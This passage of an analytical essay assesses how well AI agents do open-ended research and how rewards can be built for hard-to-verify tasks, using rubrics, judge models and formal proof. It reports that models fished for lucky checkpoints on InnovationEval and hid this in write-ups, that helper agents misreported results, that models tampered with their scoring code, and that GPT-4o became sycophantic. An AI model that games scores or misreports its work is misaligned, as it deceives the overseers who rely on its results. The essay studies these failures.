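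That was a harder test than most benchmarks, because nobody had built Apple's store as a training environment. But the goal was clear, since the app would either appear in the store or not, and the agent didn't have to decide what would make an app worth publishing.

For their next test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted a task that required the agent to make that sort of decision. Other researchers had submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but conference review is inconsistent. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written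 papers and report only the ones accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead found two research teams whose NeurIPS submissions were not yet public. They gave an agent one research question from each paper and asked the original researchers to review what it wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows a study it can't see. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a space of traits, and controlled by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

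Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting chips and full web access. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

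The agents handled the engineering better. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each found something of minor interest in the results.

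The logs show that both agents rushed the exploration between forming those promising hypotheses and writing the poor papers. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left and spent them building a case that the alarm couldn't be made in the way the question asked. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent such haste by forbidding the agents to start writing for 48 hours, but they let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

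Feedback didn't help much. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished document and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but it mixed the serious ones with many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favorably.

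They also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. They stopped following some of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without a review.

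Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train models to do better research. Both papers in their test were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the test can't show whether this reviewer was reliable.

### How much the rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the study, acknowledge that their position in the debate could have affected its design and interpretation. They recruited collaborators with other opinions, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their early conclusions.

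The agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running, might also have held the models back. The main runs used OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and a bug forced it to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the framework, and the model made sweeping changes based on single examples.

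To test whether OpenClaw had caused the failure on the TabPFN task, they repeated the task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own framework. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding and using real data that had changed over time, but it contributed nothing new. OpenClaw therefore probably doesn't explain the failure on TabPFN, though nobody repeated the personality task in Codex.

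A more serious weakness is that no human researcher attempted the same task in six days. The original teams had taken months, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. Scores of 1 and 2 show that the agents fell well short of good published research, but they don't show how the agents would compare with a competent graduate student who had a week. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a discovery.

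### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a number to aim for. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method of training language models that would score higher than a strong existing one. They compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access.

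Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared runs of similar duration and counted only changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, and their reasoning shows that they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, which looks like progress. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

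In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. One agent overturned its own main claim by testing a rival method on equal terms. Some helper agents misreported results, in five cases, but the main agent caught them each time. The difference is more likely to be because InnovationEval gave the models a score they could raise by luck. Differences in honesty between models can't fully explain it, because Sol took part in both tests, and in the shadow evaluation it reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

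InnovationEval also complicates the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work, because the models did badly even though a program could measure whether a new training method worked. In Karpathy's terms, the task was resettable and rewardable but not very efficient, because every attempt required an expensive training run. The models therefore had to choose their experiments carefully, which requires taste.

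The models lacked more than ideas, however. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. These results conflict with the simplest reading of the shadow evaluations, which is that models can do all the engineering and lack only judgment.

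InnovationEval has so far used only one training method for comparison, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Human researchers also try many methods that fail, and no one counted those failures. Fable 5 may also be a poor guide to what Anthropic's models can do, because Kirgis and colleagues note that the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Newer models still fall short on some ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

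### Research taste with a fixed problem

Models do much better at one part of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this on a fixed problem that the model does not choose. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

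The test has eight tasks, each with a limit of 40 chip-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The main measure is a model's "compute multiplier", which is 2 if the model reaches the expert's score with half as much computing power for its experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

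This is the strongest evidence so far that models can match experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, and it counts against any general claim that they have poor taste. It doesn't contradict the shadow evaluations, where much of the difficulty lay in deciding what would count as a good result. TasteVal fixes the problem and scores the outcome, so models don't have to make that decision. But models failed on InnovationEval, which also had a score, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 may simply be better than the older models that failed in the other two tests. Running it on the two shadow evaluations would help separate these explanations.

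### A lag or a widening gap

Most of these tests find that models are weaker at open-ended work than at work a program can check. Open-ended skills could be improving just as fast but some months behind, or they could be improving more slowly, in which case the gap is widening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described the second possibility as a "growing chasm".

Suppose that researchers could measure time horizons for both kinds of work, and that the horizon for verifiable work is G times as long. If both double every d months, then

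lag = d × log₂ G

An eightfold gap is three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, open-ended work is 10.8 months behind, and it stays 10.8 months behind for as long as the two rates are equal. But if open-ended work doubles only every e months, with e greater than d, then after t months the gap has grown to

G(t) = G(0) × 2^(t/d − t/e)

The table shows what happens to an eightfold gap in each case. The starting horizons of 40 hours and 5 hours are invented, because nobody has measured a time horizon for open-ended work in general.

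| Months from now | Verifiable work | Open-ended work, doubling every 3.6 months | Open-ended work, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 5 hours (10.8 months behind) | 5 hours (10.8 months behind) |
| 10.8 | 320 hours | 40 hours (10.8 months behind) | 14 hours (16.2 months behind) |
| 21.6 | 2,560 hours | 320 hours (10.8 months behind) | 40 hours (21.6 months behind) |

Even with equal growth rates, the difference in hours rises from 35 to 280 and then to 2,240, although models would be reaching each level of open-ended skill exactly 10.8 months after they reached it in verifiable work. For the forecasters, a constant lag would mostly mean a delay of about a year. Slower growth in open-ended skill would be a much bigger problem, because the missing judgment would hold research back more and more as everything else sped up.

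No test yet measures both growth rates on a common scale. METR's figure of 3.6 months is for its time-horizon tasks. Its evaluation-design test found nothing useful, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a score of zero. The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval each measure performance at one point in time, so they offer hints of improvement but no growth rate. Opus 4.8 did worse in pilot runs without extended reasoning, and Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

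Sherburn gives two rates of progress. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But measured by the models' final scores, progress has a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

Diminishing returns probably explain most of the difference. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds five points to an expert's score. A model that improves from 50 points to 60 has raised its score by only a fifth, but an expert would need four times as much computing power to make the same improvement.

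Doubling the length of a task and doubling a compute multiplier are different achievements, so neither rate can really be compared directly with METR's. If they could, the choice between them would determine whether the gap narrows or widens. Starting from an eightfold gap, a doubling time of 3.0 months for open-ended work would narrow the gap to about fivefold within a year, and one of 14.6 months would widen it to about 46-fold. The 3.0 months is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 5.0 that includes METR's 3.6. TasteVal covers only the part of research taste that has a fixed problem and a score.

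*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection to every measure of AI capability, since a small gain in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If that is right, "widening" has no definite meaning until somebody says what they are measuring.

Other evidence for a widening gap is indirect. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that are also graded by a program, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't concentrated their recent training on that kind of test, so what they choose to train on may matter as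 well as what they can check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks are moving further away from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, but this divergence could grow even if verifiable and open-ended skills improved at the same rate.

Measuring the lag in months would avoid part of the problem with units, because it requires only dates. Researchers could record when models first match a good graduate student at programming and when they first match one at running a research project, then record the same two dates for a leading expert. If the delay between the two skills is longer at the expert level, open-ended work is falling further behind. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models and more papers, which could eventually supply the dates for research projects.

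## Whether checks can be built for tasks that lack them

If open-ended skills improve slowly because they are hard to grade, the obvious remedy is to build the missing checks. Jason Wei gives a general reason to think this would help in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he argues that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check, and anyone can tell whether a website like Instagram works, although engineers needed years to build it. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this difference, since a model can make many bad attempts as long as a check picks out the good ones.

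Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score follows quality closely, and the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Under these conditions, a neural network can make many updates, each based on plenty of information.

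The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, so there are few cases of AI attempting tasks without a check. Recent tests of open-ended research add some such cases and mostly support the law, although models also did badly on InnovationEval, which had a score.

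Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent in seconds a diet that would take years to test. Preparation makes many other tasks easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests make a program easy to check. Rubrics, judge models, simulated workplaces and formal specifications are all preparation of this kind. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on LessWrong, expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. That seems right, because a company can pay for an expensive check, but spending more won't resolve a disagreement between good lawyers about strategy.

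### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, like a teacher's marking scheme. An expert writes it, and a language model reads each attempt and decides which criteria the attempt meets. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case with a single criterion, which is whether the answer is correct.

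Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a legal filing. It gives three points each for citing only real cases, meeting the court's formal requirements and raising the client's best defence, and one point for clear writing. A draft that does everything except raise the best defence earns seven of the ten points, for a score of 0.7. A pass-or-fail check would give both this draft and a blank page a zero.

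Partial credit is useful in training because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If four of eight drafts score 0.3 and four score 0.5, none is good, but the better four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model can still learn from them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' rubrics to give partial credit when training agents with GRPO.

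The best results so far come from combining rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either kind of reward alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, where an answer matcher would give full marks to a lucky guess. A system called QuRL compiles a rubric for each question from material on the web, so no expert has to write one.

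This is consistent with *Tülu 3*, where adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results worse. The tasks in that experiment already had an exact score, and the reward model added a vague one. In the newer experiment, the rubrics graded questions that had no exact check, so even a rough grade added information.

A developer can also train the judge by having experts grade many filings and training a model to predict their grades. The judge can then learn preferences that the experts find hard to put into words, but it also learns their biases, and nobody can read through its criteria to find those biases. Some judges, called process reward models, grade each step of an attempt separately, which helps with long tasks because the model being trained can learn where it went wrong.

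GRPO magnifies small errors by any of these judges. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, a pair of drafts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 gets the same advantages, −1 and +1, as a pair scoring 0.3 and 0.5. If the small difference came from the judge's inconsistency, the model learns from noise as if it were a real difference in quality.

Rubrics also leave some of the open-ended work to people. Choosing the best defence is part of what makes a legal filing hard, and in the example the lawyer has already chosen it. A model trained on thousands of such rubrics may learn to make that choice in new cases, or it may learn to include whatever rubrics usually require. Testing it on cases where experienced lawyers chose an unusual defence would help show which it had learned.

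### Simulated workplaces and the people who sell them

Rubrics are a way to grade documents, but much office work consists of finding things out, asking people and changing records. Startups therefore build virtual workplaces to train models to do entire white-collar jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) describes these workplaces as virtual machines with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser. Meta has also begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents, and OpenAI reportedly expects AI systems to learn from recordings of professionals' daily work.

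These recordings can be made without deploying AI, but they require access to people at work. A recording of an accountant's screen also shows only what the accountant did, not whether it was a good idea.

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, argues that filing a tax return is a recurring cost, whereas teaching a model to file taxes is a one-time cost. He also says that reinforcement learning is becoming effective enough to reach top scores on any evaluation. His company sells the labour that such training needs, so he has a financial interest in both claims.

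Foody's main evidence is a project in which 100 people looked for an agent's mistakes and wrote rubrics to evaluate them. At first everyone could find mistakes easily, but six months later only 20 people could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could find mistakes again. Foody concludes that companies will need human teachers for as long as people can do anything that agents can't. The story is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rubrics caused the improvement. Models improved at many things over any six months of that period, and Foody doesn't mention a comparison with a model trained without the rubrics.

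He also lists outcomes that customers care about, such as whether a tax return minimised what the client owed, whether medical advice helped the patient and whether a lesson plan helped students learn. A program can do much of the first check, because tax law specifies the calculation. For the other two, a simulated hospital or school can supply only invented patients and students, whose responses depend on how its designers assume, or a model predicts, real ones would respond.

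Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. A million tasks at a mid-range price of $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and Mechanize's estimate for computing brings the total to $3.4 billion, not counting the imitation software. That is only about a sixth of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, though spending it would not guarantee that the tasks were good.

### Proof in place of tests

Formal proof offers a much stricter check than a rubric, and AI has made proofs far easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

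In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the largest demonstration on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most real projects. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

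The team began with fuzz tests that programmers had already written. A fuzz test feeds a library many automatically generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. The team turned the expected outcome of each test, a normal exit, into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof that the statement holds for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing them all would be impossible. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, then checked each proof.

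If a program could crash, no proof was possible until someone fixed it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a common type of security hole, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, which people don't have to read because the checker verifies them.

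According to EconoTimes, the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. Within those limits, it rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that the programmers wrote into the code. A library can still pass if it returns a wrong answer without triggering any of these failures. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs of this type, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

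So the 123 libraries show that AI can turn a good check into a nearly perfect one. They are weaker evidence that it can create a check where there was none, because the rule that a program shouldn't crash applies to almost all software and people had already written the tests. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. This part of the project went further, but people had also agreed on that standard long before.

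A valid proof about a program can be almost worthless if nobody has specified what the program should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another group's method, in which a model writes small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of simple problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal specification of their output, so the checker had confirmed only properties such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written definition of a correct result. The method had never asked the model to write such specifications, so the 99.1% should not be read as the share of correct programs.

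Vempaty and colleagues then used their own method, which rejected any program without such a reference. Between 11% and 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. A definition of success can be too weak. In one of their examples, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the definition requires only that the result isn't negative. The program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7, and the proof still succeeds.

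Even with formal proof, people therefore still have to specify what they want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the software. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but researchers without a commercial interest agree. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people can skip reviewing a checked proof but must still review the definitions and the model of the machine, because an error in either can ruin the result. He expects formal verification to work best deep inside a system, in databases for example, and to fail for user interfaces, which have no single definition of correctness. Most of the open-ended work in dispute, from merger plans to research proposals, is even further from having one.

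### An index of what AI could practise

Tomei and Klein Teeselink have tried to estimate how much of the economy developers could turn into training environments. They started from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of 894 American occupations, and had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assess all 17,951 of them. The model first decided whether a task needs a physical body. If so, the task scored zero. Otherwise the model gave it between 1 and 10 on each of eight scales, with 10 the most favourable to reinforcement learning. Besides how easily someone can verify the result, the scales cover:

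- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how much the task varies from one occasion to the next
- how many decisions depend on earlier ones
- how often feedback arrives
- whether a program can operate the tools
- whether the work leaves behind something to grade

If S is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

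RL = 100 × (S − 1) / 9

so straight ones give 0 and straight tens give 100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

About 44% of the tasks scored zero because they need a body. The rest averaged 52, equivalent to about 5.7 on each scale. Data entry keyers scored highest among occupations, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. By broad group, computer and mathematical jobs averaged 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and construction 8. Among tasks that don't need a body, the lowest average scores were for variety, at 4.4, and verification, at 5.2. This fits the critics' view that checking is often the obstacle, though not the only one.

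Among digital tasks alone, Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that the occupations where language models save people time but reinforcement learning looks difficult were mostly in research, engineering and writing, including physicists, biochemists and editors. This result is awkward for the forecasters because the loop they predict depends on automating research, though AI research is more digital than biochemistry and its experiments are quicker.

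The index's validation consists mostly of agreement between models. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 scored the same tasks, and their scores for occupations correlated with Gemini's at about 0.97. The models agreed less about the level of the scores, with GLM-5.3 giving digital tasks an average of 60. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The index also correlates at 0.91 with an older index of exposure to language models, but much of that comes from both indices giving low scores to physical work. For digital tasks alone, the correlation falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 when the comparison uses the version that people scored. The two indices measure different things, so a low correlation doesn't show that either is wrong. Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared their scores with what companies automate, which they say is a natural next step.

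Averaging the eight scales is also a problem, because reinforcement learning can't work without a reward, however good the simulation. A task with the worst possible score for verification and perfect scores on the other seven scales would get 87.5, well above data entry, though few real tasks look like this because the scores tend to rise and fall together. The instructions also told the models to count methods that might plausibly work within five years, including AI judges. The index can't be evidence that AI judges will work, because its scores partly assume that they will.

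### What an imperfect judge teaches

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 5% are good. An AI judge passes 95% of the good drafts and only 10% of the bad ones, which sounds like a decent judge. It passes 47.5 good drafts on average, and 95 bad ones. Only a third of the drafts that pass are good. In general, if a share b of drafts is good, and the judge passes good drafts at rate s and bad ones at rate f, then the share of good drafts among those that pass is

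bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If half the drafts had been good, the same judge would have been right about 90% of those it passed. So for a judge of fixed quality, its approvals are least reliable on the tasks the model does worst, which are the tasks a developer most wants to train the model on.

Whether training on such a judge's verdicts makes the model worse depends on which bad drafts pass. As a simplification, suppose that after each round the model writes new drafts in the same proportions as those that just passed. If the judge's errors are random, a good draft is always 9.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one, and good drafts soon make up most of the total. But suppose the judge always passes one kind of bad draft, such as a polished one with a confidently stated mistake, and never passes any other kind. These make up 9.5% of the original 1,000 drafts, so the overall pass rate for bad drafts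 is still 10%.

| Rounds of training | Good drafts if errors are random | Good drafts if polished mistakes always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 83% | 32% |
| 3 | 98% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99% | 24% |
| 50 | over 99% | 4% |

After one round, the two judges look the same. By the fiftieth, the model trained with the randomly noisy judge writes almost nothing but good drafts. The model trained with the judge that has a consistent blind spot writes almost nothing but polished mistakes, because that judge passes them every time and passes good drafts only 95% of the time. This model's score from its judge keeps rising throughout. Random noise therefore slows training somewhat, while a consistent blind spot can ruin it, and a judge's overall error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

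Real models do find blind spots in checks, as DeepSeek's did with AI judges. In 2025, METR caught leading models tampering with the code that scored them, and in 2026 models knowingly inflated their results on InnovationEval. The agents in the shadow evaluations, which had no score to maximize, showed no significant reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking varies greatly with the model and the task.

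One reply is to build better judges. In the example, most of the benefit comes from rejecting more bad work. Passing every good draft would raise the share of passed drafts that are good only from 33% to 34%, whereas passing 1% of bad drafts instead of 10% would raise it to 83%. Judges could improve along with the models they grade, particularly if they can search for sources and run code, but the model in training also gets better at producing convincing mistakes.

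Developers can also combine checks. If a second judge is as good as the first and makes its errors independently, 83% of the drafts that pass both are good, but a second judge that makes the same errors as the first adds nothing. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on the same experts' grades, may well make the same errors. Combining an AI judge with an exact check of some part of the work, such as whether every case cited in a legal filing exists, works better because the two fail in different ways.

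Human audits can catch what both checks miss, but there aren't enough people to check everything. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Claude Mythos Preview identified 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and found that 90.8% were real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, which the company blamed on a shortage of reviewers. The 90.8% applies to the rest only if the firms reviewed a representative sample.

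Estimating how good a judge is takes far fewer people than replacing it. In the example, experts could grade a random sample of 300 drafts that passed and estimate the share of good ones to within about five percentage points, even if the judge had graded many millions. They would have to repeat the audit during training, because training keeps pushing the model towards flaws the judge misses. The audit also catches only mistakes that experts can recognise. If the judge passes drafts that make a false claim about a treatment, and doctors believe the claim too, their audit will confirm the judge's grades, and the error will be discovered only when patients fail to recover.

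## What feedback from real use supplies

People arguing about "real-world data" often fail to distinguish feedback from live use, such as a patient's failure to recover, from two other inputs to training. These are records of past human work, such as the code changes from which Reflection built its tasks, and judgments by hired experts, such as a lawyer's rubric. A company can buy or collect both without deploying the model it is training, so only a need for feedback from live use would count against the forecasters.

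Current training uses mostly existing records and the judgment of paid workers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training after pretraining as relying mainly on fixed collections of verifiable questions, demonstrations and ratings, which developers gather outside natural conversation. Chat services also provide data from live use. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their responses, though users can opt out. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) covers leaked documents that describe people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. In that work, the problems come from users but the judgment does not. The leading companies publish too little to show how much live use adds.

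Some records of human work include its results. Before Meta offered Facebook advertisers an AI writing tool, they were already testing several human-written texts for the same ad, so Meta knew which texts drew more clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used such comparisons to train a reward model, which they then used to train an ad-writing model. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the ad-writing model's ads had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those of a model that only imitated selected examples. The training feedback came from real use of texts written by people, not by the model. Any organisation that has recorded what its staff did and how it turned out could do something similar. Delayed results were hard to use even here, since Meta would have preferred to count purchases but found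 them too rare.

### The "Goodhart Singularity"

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the best argument that live use is indispensable. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed accepts for the sake of argument that AI will automate AI research, but denies that the resulting "datacenter of geniuses" would soon be superhuman at everything else.

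He starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. For most work they have nothing to practise on, because the text they learn from describes the work without recording how anyone did it. Code is an exception because the text is the work. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a startup, but it has no step-by-step record of a successful negotiation comparable to a code repository, so learning more from each example wouldn't help there.

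Reed gives two reasons to doubt that the geniuses could simulate the missing practice. First, they couldn't tell whether the simulation was right, so they might spend a year getting better at a test that no longer matched the job. Second, some of the information doesn't exist yet, so no simulator could supply it, however good it was. Whether customers will want a product, for example, depends on choices they haven't made, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed concludes that only slow and expensive interaction with the world supplies the problems worth solving and the evidence of having solved them.

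The point about customers is the hardest to answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Reed's, because a company can learn a lot about customers from a few hundred of them without deploying its model across the economy. Reed's claim that most tasks have no usable data is also too strong. Organisations hold many private records, as Meta did, and he expects the owners of such records to gain bargaining power. The evidence from small models is consistent with his claim that practice transfers poorly, but for the largest models he relies mostly on not having seen good evidence of transfer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay replied that models may suddenly start to generalise after some unknown amount of training.

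### What an environment may leave out

Rare cases are the simplest example. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that causes trouble. A developer who samples 1,000 real requests to build training tasks has about a 90% chance of missing that kind, while a service that handles a million requests a day will receive about 100 of them.

Users also apply standards that nobody wrote down. When Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026, it said that the model's communication style and level of effort matter to users but that existing benchmarks measure them poorly.

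Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure how much users' objections help models correct their answers. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had models revise the answer with and without seeing the objection. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In the cases where only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the corrected one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

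These figures are uncertain because another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checks. It agreed with them much more in a second experiment, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, the judge that compared answers chose the large model's corrected answer 55% of the time and the small model's 81%. An automatic grader can therefore miss a real correction even when the mistake is known, though how often depends a lot on the answers. The experiment tested revision, not training, but a developer who trained a model on that judge's preferences would often reward the wrong answer.

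What people want from a model also changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In September 2024, one of Meta's reward models agreed with annotators' choices only 61% of the time in the annotators' own conversations with the characters. By the end of October, agreement had fallen to the level of guessing, and it stayed at 50 to 51% through December, across three batches of such conversations. The chat model was also changing over those months, so changing tastes can't be the whole explanation.

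Delayed outcomes are harder to learn from, and live use doesn't automatically reveal them. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, along with several other changes. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People liked the answers when they read them, but ratings given then couldn't reflect how the advice worked out.

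### The cost of waiting

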